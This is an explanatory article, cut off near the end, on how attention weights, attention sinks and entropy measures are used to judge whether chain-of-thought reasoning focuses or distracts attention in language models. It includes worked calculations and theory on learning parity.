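# Do reasoning steps focus or distract attention in language models?

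## What are attention weights, and where do reasoning steps enter?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a numeral or a punctuation mark. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the text, and all the text so far becomes the input for the next step. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop as the starting point for a theory of why written-out reasoning helps.

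Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Since 2022 researchers have known that many models answer multi-step questions better when the text includes reasoning steps before the answer. One explanation is that the steps focus the model's attention on what matters, but there are conflicting findings that they draw attention away from the question or the instructions. Much of the evidence on both sides consists of attention weights, which are easier to interpret once you have calculated a few.

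### One attention row by hand

Most current language models are variants of the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and outputs an updated one. Every attention layer contains many heads, units that carry out the same calculation with different learned parameters. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of all visible tokens. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value goes into the result.

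Suppose the input has four tokens: a start marker, "3", "plus" and "6". The head is processing "6", whose query is (2, 1, 0, 1). The numbers in this example are invented, and the vectors have only four entries, while real heads commonly use keys with 64 or 128. To score "3", whose key is (3, 0, −2, −2), the head multiplies matching entries and adds the results: 6 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 4. It then divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, here √4 = 2, because long vectors would otherwise give very large scores. Finally, the softmax function raises the constant e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the total, here 31.2.

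| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.644 | (0.1, 0) | (0.06, 0) |
| "3" | (3, 0, −2, −2) | 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.237 | (4, 0) | (0.95, 0) |
| "plus" | (1, −3, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.032 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.03) |
| "6" | (0, 3, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.087 | (1, 3) | (0.09, 0.26) |

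The four attention weights form one attention row and sum to 1. Adding up the last column gives the head's output, (1.10, 0.29). The layer combines this with the outputs of its other heads and adds the result to the vector for "6". A mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The row for "plus" would therefore have only three entries.

In this row, the start marker has 64% of the weight but contributes almost nothing to the output because its value vector is so short. Most of the output comes from "3", which has less than a quarter of the weight. How much weight and influence differ in real models has to be measured experimentally.

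### Thousands of rows per token

Each head computes its own row for each token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the layer and head counts for Meta's Llama 3.1 family. The smallest model has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 rows per token. The largest has 126 layers of 128 heads, which makes 16,128 rows per token and more than three million for a 200-token answer.

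A figure with a single "attention map" therefore shows either one head or an average over many, and the choice matters. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on protecting models from harmful retraining, compares two heads of Llama3-8B-Instruct. The one in the last layer puts a lot of weight on a single token, while the one in the first layer puts little on that token. If one head gave the first token a weight of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, the average of 0.5 would describe neither head.

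Some recent models have fewer rows to inspect. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 93 layers and 96 heads, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Only 24 of those layers compute softmax rows over the whole preceding text, which makes 2,304 rows per token. The other 69 compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory and produce no such rows. In the successor, K3.1 Pro, even the 24 layers attend to at most 2,048 selected tokens at a time, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) covers seven recent models that combine the two kinds of layer and reports that a median of a quarter of their layers have access to the whole text. For such models, an attention map leaves out most of the layers through which earlier text can affect the answer.

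### The attention sink

Softmax makes each query's attention weights sum to 1, even when no key matches the query well. In trained models, the surplus weight goes mostly to one token, usually the first, whatever that token is. This token is called the attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines the sink by the mismatch between its very high weight and the very little information it carries. In Llama-2-7B, the first two layers attend mainly to the most recent tokens, and the sink dominates in later layers.

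The toy row imitates how real attention sinks work. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has unusually short key and value vectors, but that its key still scores high because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. A head that puts its weight on this token adds almost nothing to the current token's vector, which effectively turns the head off. Barbero and colleagues show this for one head in Google's Gemma 7B, which attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, which has the smallest value vector in the sequence. They argue that sinks are useful because they keep the vectors of different tokens from blending together over many layers.

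The usual size of the sink depends on the model and on how one counts.

- In Llama 3.1, Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their weight on average. They found 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.
- Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, measured the average weight on the first token: 0.84 and 0.86 in two small Llama 3.2 models, 0.68 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and only 0.08 in the very small Pythia-70M. They counted only attention to the first 64 tokens, so the shares of complete rows are lower.
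- Alibaba's Qwen team found 46.7% on the first token, averaged over all layers of a model of their own, and 83% in one layer, as Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*.

A conventional model of useful size can be expected to put something like half or more of its attention weight on the first token, but changes to the architecture can reduce that share. When Qiu and colleagues added a gate that can shrink a head's output towards zero, the average weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qwen3-Next uses such a gate, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS gives each head a learned parameter that can absorb the surplus attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test in which the first token remained a sink in several heads despite a learned parameter of this kind. Kimi K3 also has gates, but its technical report contains no sink measurements,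 as Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) note in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* Their own gated model, with about a million parameters, did not reproduce the Qwen result, so the effect may require a larger model.

This matters for claims about focus because a growing sink lowers the shares of the question, the instructions and any reasoning steps, even if their relative proportions stay the same. If the sink takes 0.64 of a row, for example, they share the remaining 0.36.

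### Where reasoning steps enter

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning written out in words before an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt first included a similar problem about tennis balls with only its answer, 11, and the model answered 27 to the apple problem. When the tennis-ball example also spelled out its steps (two cans of three balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model generated its own steps and reached the correct answer, 9.

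A model can also produce reasoning steps without an example in the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model generated its reasoning. They then prompted the model again with the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get the final answer.

Reasoning models need neither device, because their developers train them to generate a long chain of thought before the final answer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) lists OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as early examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning written in a conversational style, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high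 score. Special markers often separate the reasoning from the answer, as in the templates that *PrAg-PO* (2026) reproduces. A model's reasoning trace is the chain of thought it generates itself, with or without prompting.

For the apple problem, the text in view just before the model produces its final number differs as follows:

| Setting | Visible text |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | The apple question, perhaps after a tennis-ball question with its bare answer |
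| Worked example with reasoning | The tennis-ball question, its steps and its answer; the apple question; the model's own steps (23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9) |
| Instruction to think step by step | The apple question; the added sentence; the model's own steps |
| Reasoning model | Any instructions; the apple question; a reasoning trace, often longer and with checks or fresh starts |

A prompt with a worked example involves two sets of reasoning steps, the ones a person wrote about tennis balls and the ones the model generates about apples. Findings about the attention that the tennis-ball steps receive may not apply to the apple steps. A measurement taken at the end of the question can only detect an effect of the example or the instruction, because the model has not yet generated its own steps.

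Reasoning steps can have a large effect on accuracy. Kojima and colleagues tested one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The model solved 10.4% when given only the question and 40.7% when also told to think step by step. With eight examples, it solved 15.6% if they gave only answers and 48.7% if they included reasoning. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the instruction to think step by step lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. Hu and colleagues derive from their theory that examples with steps can do worse than examples without them if the steps carry too little information. Any account of how steps focus attention therefore also has to explain why they sometimes fail to help.

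*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that explicit requests for steps have since become more popular relative to worked examples with reasoning. Reasoning models have made such requests unnecessary in many cases. Kimi K3 always generates a reasoning trace, and its developers require users to send earlier traces back with each new turn of a conversation, so the old reasoning stays in the context alongside the new question.

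### Three meanings of "focus"

Saying that reasoning steps focus attention can mean that they make it less spread out over the visible tokens, which researchers usually express as lower attention entropy. In this sense, steps distract attention when they spread it more widely.

The claim that reasoning steps focus attention can also be about relevance, meaning that a larger share of attention goes to the text that matters, such as the numbers in the question. Distraction then means that attention shifts to other text, for example from the instructions to the model's own steps. The claim can also be about influence, meaning that the relevant text affects the answer more than it would have without the steps. A distracting step then makes the answer depend less on the question or the instructions, regardless of the attention weights.

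One of these claims can be true while another is false, even in the toy row. Suppose some added text changed the row's weights from 0.644, 0.237, 0.032 and 0.087 to 0.90, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04. Attention would be more concentrated, but the share on the two numbers would drop from 0.324 to 0.09. If the weights instead stayed the same and the value vector of "3" doubled, "3" would contribute twice as much to the output.

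Relevance also changes as the reasoning proceeds. Once the model has generated "23 − 20 = 3", the next sum needs that 3 and the 6 from the question, but no longer needs the 23 or the 20. Less attention to the question at that point could be a sign of sound reasoning. A low share of attention to an instruction such as "answer in French" is more likely to be a problem, because the instruction still applies when the answer begins.

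Measuring a token's influence on the output requires tools other than attention weights. A saliency score uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if the token's vector changed very slightly. In an intervention, researchers actually change the text, the attention weights or the activations (the numbers inside the network) and measure what happens to the output. In a simple intervention on text, Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning in their worked examples to after the answer. Accuracy was then about the same as with no reasoning, which suggests that the gain from reasoning depends on steps the model generates before it gives an answer.

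## How is the spread of attention measured, and when does the measure mislead?

To compare prompts with and without reasoning steps, researchers have to reduce thousands or even millions of attention rows to a few numbers. Most use entropy, which measures how widely a row is spread, or the share of a row that falls on a chosen stretch of text. The result also depends on decisions that papers often leave unstated, and some of these can change the finding from focus to distraction.

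### The basic measures

The attention weights in the toy row from the previous section are 0.644 for the start marker, 0.237 for "3", 0.032 for "plus" and 0.087 for "6". In the formulas below, aᵢ is the attention weight of token i, n is the number of visible tokens, and log is the natural logarithm.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the toy row |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ | 0.947 |
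| Normalized attention entropy | H / log n | 0.947 / 1.386 = 0.683 |
| Segment share | Sum of aᵢ over the segment | 0.237 + 0.087 = 0.324 for the two numbers |
| Even-attention baseline for that share | Tokens in the segment / n | 2 / 4 = 0.5 |

Attention entropy is 0 if one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, log n, if all n tokens have the same weight. The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats. Some papers use base 2, which gives bits and makes every value 1.44 times as large. Raising e to the power of the entropy in nats converts it into a number of tokens. The toy row's entropy of 0.947 nats corresponds to 2.6 tokens, so the row is about as spread out as one that divides its weight evenly over two or three tokens.

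A segment's share of attention is hard to interpret without the even-attention baseline, which is the share the segment would get if every token had the same weight. The two numbers in the toy input make up half of its tokens but receive only 0.324 of the weight, against a baseline of 0.5, so they look neglected. If we remove the start marker and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, the numbers' share is 0.91 against a baseline of 0.67, so they look favored.

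Papers also use the name "attention entropy" for other quantities. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023), a paper on fairness in language models, averages the heads of a layer and then applies softmax a second time, although the weights already sum to 1. The second softmax flattens the row, so the entropy of weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 rises from 0.17 nats to 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) uses the name for the entropy of token importance across a whole sequence, rather than for the entropy of a single row.

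### Entropy of the next-token prediction

The same formula gives the entropy of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. This next-token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, whereas attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention over the tokens already in the text.

How widely a model spreads its attention is only weakly related to how uncertain its prediction is. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, measured both for 97,995 tokens of model-generated reasoning and found a correlation of only −0.19. Predictions of words such as "Wait" and "Maybe" tended to be uncertain even though attention was concentrated. Words such as "minus" and "divide" were often easy to predict even though attention was widely spread.

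Next-token entropy can be mistaken for a measure of attention. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, found that prompts with worked reasoning lower this entropy compared with standard prompts. They introduce the measure as a way to see how the model's "attention was divided across vocabulary", but it doesn't use attention weights. Their result is evidence that reasoning makes models more certain of their next word, but it doesn't show which parts of the prompt the models attend to.

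Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) point out in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* that next-token entropy mixes the choice of a connective such as "wait" or "thus" with the choice of substantive content. They split the vocabulary into these two groups and calculated how much each contributes. In models with extra mathematical training or training on another model's reasoning, connectives and formatting drove 26% to 41% of the selection when picking the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Measures of attention spread similarly need to separate the sink from the other tokens in each attention row.

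### Keeping or dropping the sink

Let s be the sink's attention weight. The other tokens share what remains, so each of their weights can be written as (1 − s)πⱼ, where the πⱼ are the content weights rescaled to sum to 1. Substituting these into the entropy formula gives

H = −s log s − Σ (1 − s)πⱼ log[(1 − s)πⱼ].

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the πⱼ sum to 1, so this becomes

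H = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) − (1 − s) Σ πⱼ log πⱼ.

The first two terms are the entropy of a two-way split between the sink and everything else, written H_b(s). The last sum, with its minus sign, is the content entropy. Therefore

H = H_b(s) + (1 − s) H(content).

For the toy row, with s = 0.644, this gives 0.651 + 0.356 × 0.832 = 0.947, as before.

Now take a row with a sink and four content tokens of equal weight, and let only the sink grow:

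| Sink share s | H_b(s) | (1 − s) × content entropy | Attention entropy | Normalized | Content entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.861 | 1.386 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.416 | 1.027 | 0.638 | 1.386 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.464 | 0.288 | 1.386 |

Attention entropy falls by two thirds, from 1.386 to 0.464 nats. Researchers who reported only this number could conclude that attention had become much more focused, even though the four content tokens still split their part of the attention equally. Dividing the entropy by log n does not help, because n stays the same.

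Including the sink can also reverse which of two rows looks more focused. In an example from Papamichalis and Ruane, one row has weights 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025, and another has 0.5, 0.4995 and 0.0005, with the sink's weight listed first. With the sink included, the first row looks more focused (its entropy is 0.233 nats, against 0.697 for the second). Without the sink, the first row splits its attention evenly between the two remaining tokens (0.693), while the second puts nearly all of it on one (0.008).

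Such disagreements were common in their measurements of ten trained models. From one layer to the next, attention entropy and content entropy moved in opposite directions in 9% of cases in an image model and in 18% to 47% of cases in the nine language models. They also drew 50,000 sets of three heads per model and asked which of two heads was more similar to the third. Dropping the sink changed the answer for 17% to 47% of the sets, depending on the model and on which of three standard distance measures they used. The range for the language models alone was 31% to 47%, where chance would give 50%.

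Dropping the sink does not always give a better measure. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of a model's heads that looked most redundant according to a similarity measure, then measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. For Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15 to 2,094 when the similarity measure included the sink, and to 71 when it did not. Including the sink worked better for Pythia-1.4B, where perplexity rose from 20 to 33 with the sink and to 593 without it. The sink's size can therefore carry information about what a head does, so it is safest to report the sink share and the content entropy separately.

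Attention entropy often falls as a model trains, and researchers watch for a drastic fall, called entropy collapse, because it can accompany instability. Papamichalis and Ruane examined saved checkpoints of five Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, attention entropy fell from 3.63 to 1.52 nats, while content entropy changed by only 0.6. The share of the fall not explained by lower content entropy was 30% at 70 million parameters, 53% at 160 million, 70% at 410 million, 95% at 1 billion and 79% at 1.4 billion. The sink therefore explains most of the fall in the larger models, but content attention did become more concentrated in the smallest.

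In the calculation behind these percentages, H_b(s) rose in all five models, so the whole fall in attention entropy came from the other term, (1 − s) × content entropy. In the larger models, that product shrank mainly because 1 − s did. These percentages are exploratory, because Papamichalis and Ruane calculated them after an earlier prediction had failed, and they cover only one model family. Before the runs, Papamichalis and Ruane had predicted that a different measure of content spread would stay roughly flat while attention entropy fell. That measure changed by 57%, 72% and 85% in the three smallest models and by 42% in the largest, and came close to flat only at 1 billion parameters (16%).

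Their rule for predicting whether a model's heads are best compared with or without the sink did no better. They fixed the rule before testing it on three new models. It was right for DistilGPT2 and wrong for OPT-125M, and it made no prediction for SmolLM2-135M. These failures don't affect the entropy formula, which is exact. It is still unclear when the sink's share matters for a model's behavior.

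Dropping the sink also requires deciding which tokens belong to it. Some researchers remove the first token and others the first four, and this choice alone changed between 1% and 21% of the head comparisons under one common distance measure. A strong sink can also occur later in the text. Rizwan and colleagues note that entropy is near zero whenever one position takes nearly all the weight, wherever that position is. In reasoning models, the markers around the reasoning trace may also be sinks. *ThinkLess* (2025) reports that deeper layers shift their attention to these markers and interprets this as a sign that the markers store a compressed version of the reasoning. If so, excluding them as sinks would discard attention that matters, but if not, keeping them would make the reasoning look more heavily used than it is.

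### Longer text changes every measure

Reasoning steps make a prompt longer. Attention spread evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.6 nats, while attention spread evenly over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 6.9 nats. Raw entropy can therefore make a long prompt look distracting simply because it has more tokens.

*LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that a head's attention entropy must eventually grow with the number of tokens if its scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose all scores lie between −B and B. Each exponential in the softmax is then at most e^B, and the n exponentials add up to at least n × e^(−B), so no token can have a weight above e^(2B)/n. Entropy is the weighted average of the weights' negative logarithms, so it is at least log n − 2B. With B = 1, a head has an entropy of at least 2.6 nats over 100 tokens and at least 4.9 over 1,000. With B = 4, the bound is below zero even at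 1,000 tokens and adds no constraint, since entropy is never negative. A head with a wide range of scores can therefore stay focused in a long text.

Attention heads differ in whether their entropy grows with the length of the text. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) plots entropy against position for every head of one model. Most heads kept a constant entropy, but those in the lower layers stayed close to the maximum of log n, so their attention became more spread out as the text grew. These lower-layer heads will tend to make the average over all heads rise with length.

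Li and colleagues correct for text length by default, dividing entropy by log n, but this creates the opposite bias for heads that attend to a fixed number of tokens. Consider a head that attends evenly to ten tokens and ignores the rest. Its raw entropy is log 10, or 2.3 nats, at any length. Its normalized entropy is log 10 / log 100 = 0.50 in a 100-token text and log 10 / log 1,000 = 0.33 in a 1,000-token text, so the head appears more focused in the longer text even though it still attends evenly to ten tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives the general formula for a head that attends evenly to k of n tokens as log k / log n.

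Li and colleagues compared the fifth of tokens with the lowest attention entropy in each response with the fifth that had the highest, and one result depended on whether they normalized entropy. Under normalized entropy, the low-entropy tokens drew on slightly more distant text. Under raw entropy, the high-entropy tokens did, partly because raw entropy rises as more text becomes visible. Under every definition they tried, low-entropy tokens needed fewer positions to accumulate a given amount of attention. Counting the tokens that make up, say, 90% of the attention in a row is therefore a useful alternative, although a large sink distorts that count too.

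Entropy is easier to interpret when the text stays the same, because extra text cannot then explain a difference. In *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (2024), a model processed pieces of its context separately and then attended to all of them. Attention entropy was much higher than when the model processed the same context as a whole, and across conditions its correlation with performance on a language-modeling task was about 0.95. This correlation does not establish that the spread of attention caused the errors, and the separately processed pieces also had shorter key vectors.

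Segment shares have the same problem with length. Suppose a 50-token question is half of a 100-token prompt and receives 60% of the attention. Adding 400 tokens of reasoning lowers the question's share to 20%, but it also lowers the even-attention baseline from 50% to 10%. The question now gets twice its even share, up from 1.2 times, although the drop from 60% to 20% looks like a severe loss.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studies models that choose actions from images and text. It compares the shares of attention that go to image tokens, prompt tokens and tokens the model has already generated, with and without a chain of thought, but does not correct for the number of tokens in each group. A chain of thought adds generated tokens, so the image and prompt shares would fall even if the model spread its attention evenly over all tokens.

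Other researchers divide each segment's share by its number of tokens. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, calculate the average weight per token for the supplied context, A(context), and for the newly generated text, A(new). Their lookback ratio is A(context) / [A(context) + A(new)], which equals 0.5 if context tokens and new tokens receive the same average weight. They used the ratios of all heads in a simple classifier to detect statements that a source document does not support, and it did slightly better than one based on the model's hidden states. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026) likewise uses per-token averages to compare attention to images and text of different lengths.

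This correction can go too far, as normalized entropy does. If a head attends to only one number in the reasoning, with a weight of 0.3, the average weight per reasoning token is 0.03 in a 10-token trace and 0.003 in a 100-token trace. The total share is the better measure for that head, while the per-token average is better for a head that spreads its attention over the whole segment. If a paper reports both, readers can see whether its conclusion depends on the choice of measure.

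### Averaging before or after taking the entropy

Suppose one head puts all its weight on "3" and another puts all its weight on "6". Each has an entropy of 0, so their mean entropy is 0. Averaging the two attention rows first gives 0.5 on each number and an entropy of 0.693 nats, which makes the heads look divided even though each attends to a single number.

Averaging attention across heads before computing entropy overestimates the spread within individual heads whenever they attend to different tokens. The entropy of the averaged row is never lower than the average entropy of the separate rows, and with 32 heads it can be up to log 32, or about 3.5 nats, higher. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which analyzes a model for tabular data, calls it incorrect to average attention over different inputs before computing entropy, because this systematically overestimates the spread.

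Li and colleagues nevertheless average all heads in a layer before measuring the spread. This is defensible if the aim is to describe which tokens the layer as a whole draws on. But the measured spread can rise either because each head has become less focused or because the heads have started to attend to different things. Reasoning steps could plausibly cause the second, for example if one head attends to the last calculation and another to the question, and it would be odd to call that distraction.

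Averaging the heads' shares for a segment gives the same result as computing the segment's share from the averaged row. The average can still hide large differences between heads.

### Which positions, layers and heads count

Researchers also have to choose which tokens' attention rows to include. *Integral Transformer* (2025) measures entropy only at the last token, because that token has the most text to attend to. Rizwan and colleagues average over all positions. The two methods can give different results for the same response. In one worked example from Li and colleagues, attention entropy was high while the model set up an equation, fell during routine algebra, and rose again when a new step began. Researchers could also take the lowest value over all positions, but a single sharply focused row would then decide the result, and a longer text is more likely to contain one.

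The measured spread also depends on the layer. In *ThinkLess*, attention is spread broadly over the whole reasoning trace in the early layers but is concentrated in the deeper ones.

Averaging entropy over every head can also mislead, because it dilutes changes that occur in only some heads. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) finds that some heads have almost zero entropy for every query, while in others entropy varies from query to query. If entropy stays fixed in three quarters of a model's heads, a shift of 0.4 nats in the remaining quarter changes the average by only 0.1 nats. Researchers can avoid this by measuring only the responsive heads, but if they select heads that show the expected effect and then measure the effect on the same data, they are likely to overestimate it.

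*Attention Maps Know When to Think* (Cho, Jun and colleagues, 2026) uses a very specific measure of attention spread in a task where models locate an object in an image from an indirect description. It takes the attention from a single start token to the image, ignores all text tokens, averages the heads, and computes entropy in the three layers where entropy varied most across 1,000 other examples. On new examples, a chain of thought tended to help when entropy was high and to hurt when it was low, with a correlation of 0.60 between entropy and the benefit. This is a good result for predicting when reasoning is worthwhile, but the paper measured attention without any reasoning in the text, so it does not show whether reasoning then focuses attention.

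Measuring segment shares also requires choosing a segment. The whole prompt's share of attention can stay constant while attention moves from the question to the instructions, so some studies track only attention to the stated constraints.

### A checklist for reading a study

- Check that the entropy comes from attention weights and not from next-token probabilities, and that the formula is the standard one.
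- Look for the sink share and the content entropy as separate numbers, along with a statement of which tokens count as sinks. If only total entropy is given, a growing sink may explain a fall.
- Compare the number of tokens in each condition. The best control is unrelated text of the same length as the reasoning. Without one, a fall in raw entropy despite a longer text is more convincing than a fall in normalized entropy, provided that the sink did not grow. A rise in normalized entropy is likewise better evidence of distraction than a rise in raw entropy.
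- For any segment share, divide the segment's tokens by all visible tokens to get the even-attention baseline, and see whether the share moved relative to it.
- Find out whether the authors averaged heads before or after computing entropy. If before, the heads may simply have attended to different tokens.
- Note whether the rows come from the end of the question, from the reasoning or from the final answer, and whether the authors chose the layers and heads before they saw the effect.

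## Does reasoning text make attention more concentrated?

The strongest evidence that reasoning steps focus attention comes from a very simple task. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task with and without written steps and proved why the steps help. They then looked for the same effect in a pretrained model reading school math problems. The result for the small transformers is solid, but the test on math problems is much weaker.

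### Parity with five bits

The task is to compute the parity of k bits at secret positions in a string of n bits. The correct output is 1 if those k bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The positions stay the same throughout training, but nothing in the text reveals them, so the model has to work them out from examples.

In Wen and colleagues' five-bit example, the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4, and the input is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The secret bits are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer, their parity, is 0. Without steps, the training text consists of the input, a separator (always 0) and the answer. With steps, the text after the separator gives the running parity after each secret bit: 0, 1 and then 0, which is the answer.

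| Token to predict | Running parity so far | Input bit needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0 (the separator) | Bit 1, which is 0 | 0 |
| Second step | 0 | Bit 2, which is 1 | 1 |
| Answer | 1 | Bit 4, which is 1 | 0 |

Each new token depends on the previous token and one bit of the input. The model is already processing the previous token, so attention only has to fetch that bit.

Without steps, the answer depends on all three secret bits at once, and knowing only one of them doesn't help predict it. Among random inputs whose first bit is 0, for example, the answer is 1 half of the time. The model therefore has to find all three secret positions together, from ten possible sets, rather than one by one. With 20 bits and six secret positions, there are 38,760 possible sets. With steps, a single position predicts each step once the running parity is known. The second step, for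 example, always equals bit 2 when the running parity is 0 and the opposite of bit 2 when it is 1.

### What the theorems prove

Wen and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can represent the parity function without any reasoning steps. So if such a model fails to learn parity, the cause is not a lack of capacity.

They then prove that without steps, learning to do even slightly better than guessing takes a number of examples exponential in k, 2^Ω(k). This holds for gradient descent with limited memory and a fixed number of passes over the data, because the network can't store enough information about past examples to infer the secret positions.

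With steps, about n examples are enough for perfect accuracy, apart from logarithmic factors (written Õ(n)). The theorem also describes the attention that results. Let S(i) be the secret position needed at step i, and let aᵢⱼ be the attention weight that step i gives to token j. After training,

|aᵢⱼ − 1[j = S(i)]| < 1/n⁸,

where the bracket is 1 if j is the needed position and 0 otherwise. Nearly all the weight is on one token, so the row's entropy is close to 0.

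The proof divides training into three phases. Attention starts evenly spread over all tokens. In the first phase, the feedforward part of the layer, which processes each token's vector after attention, learns the correlation between the needed bit and the next token. This correlation then produces a gradient that increases attention to the needed bit until it receives almost all of the attention. Finally, the feedforward part learns to combine that bit with the running parity. Without reasoning steps, there is no such correlation to learn in the first phase if k is greater than 1, because no single bit is correlated with the answer.

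These theorems apply only to very long inputs, because they require k to lie between n/log⁵(n/δ) and n/log⁴(n/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 100,000 bits and δ = 0.1, k can be at most 2. The experiments used 20 to 100 bits and often many more secret positions, so they provide separate evidence rather than a direct test of the theorems.

The proof also assumes that each step needs exactly one earlier token, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Ordinary reasoning steps often need more, such as both numbers in "3 + 6". Even in parity, the concentration comes partly from the task itself. A head that read six secret bits at once with equal weight would have an entropy of log 6, or 1.79 nats, while a head that reads one bit per step can have an entropy of 0.

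### Training runs with and without steps

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with one to four layers and one to four heads per layer. They gave each model fresh examples until it first reached perfect accuracy on held-out data, up to a limit of 10 million examples. With 30 bits, the number of examples needed without reasoning steps grew exponentially as the number of secret positions, k, rose from 1 to 4, and steps reduced it greatly. With 100 bits and no steps, a model with one layer and one head could not learn four or more secret positions within the limit. With steps, it succeeded for k from 20 to 100, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to k.

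Attention in these models matched the theory. In a one-head model trained with reasoning steps on 40 bits, 20 of them in secret positions, each step attended mainly to the secret bit it needed.

Models could also learn without steps if they saw the same examples many times, which the theorem about a fixed number of passes does not rule out. The researchers trained models without steps on 10,000 examples of 20 bits with six secret positions for 1,000 epochs, or full passes over the data. Almost all combinations of layers and heads eventually reached perfect accuracy, but a model trained with steps reached it in 5 epochs. With 12 secret positions, no model without steps did better than chance in any setting they tried, while models with steps needed 6 epochs.

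In a model with four layers of four heads, trained on 30 bits with three secret positions, normalized attention entropy dropped rapidly at the same time as accuracy jumped, both with and without reasoning steps. The order of events is clearer in the slower runs without steps on the 20-bit task. With 50,000 training examples, entropy began to fall while the model's error was still on a plateau. Once all heads had concentrated their attention, the error dropped to zero and accuracy jumped to 100%. With a million examples, the same architecture failed to learn and its entropy stayed high.

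In the successful run without steps, the model also ended with concentrated attention. Low entropy therefore went with having learned parity, and the steps brought the model to that point much sooner. The early fall in entropy fits the idea that learning requires concentrated attention, but the researchers did not test this by forcing attention to stay spread out or become concentrated.

Attention did not need to be concentrated in every layer. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues show a model with two layers and two heads per layer, trained with reasoning steps. In the first layer, at least one head attended to each secret bit. In the second, attention was spread almost evenly over all tokens. They suggest that the first layer had already gathered enough information and passed it on. Averaging over both layers would have hidden much of the concentration in the first.

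Other theoretical work supports the finding that reasoning steps speed up learning. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) gives a separate proof of a similar result for a one-layer transformer. *CoT Information* (Altabaa et al., 2025) develops a general theory of how much training on reasoning steps can speed up learning, but it does not address attention.

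Reasoning steps can help during training even if the finished model never writes them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn parity under a training schedule that moves the intermediate steps into the model's internal activations. The benefit of training on steps is therefore separate from the effect of having steps in the text when a model answers.

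### The test on school math problems

Wen and colleagues tested whether reasoning text concentrates attention in already trained models, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They used Qwen2-7B, a general language model from Alibaba, and Qwen2-Math-7B, a version trained further on mathematical text that included worked reasoning. Each model has 28 layers, with 28 attention heads per layer.

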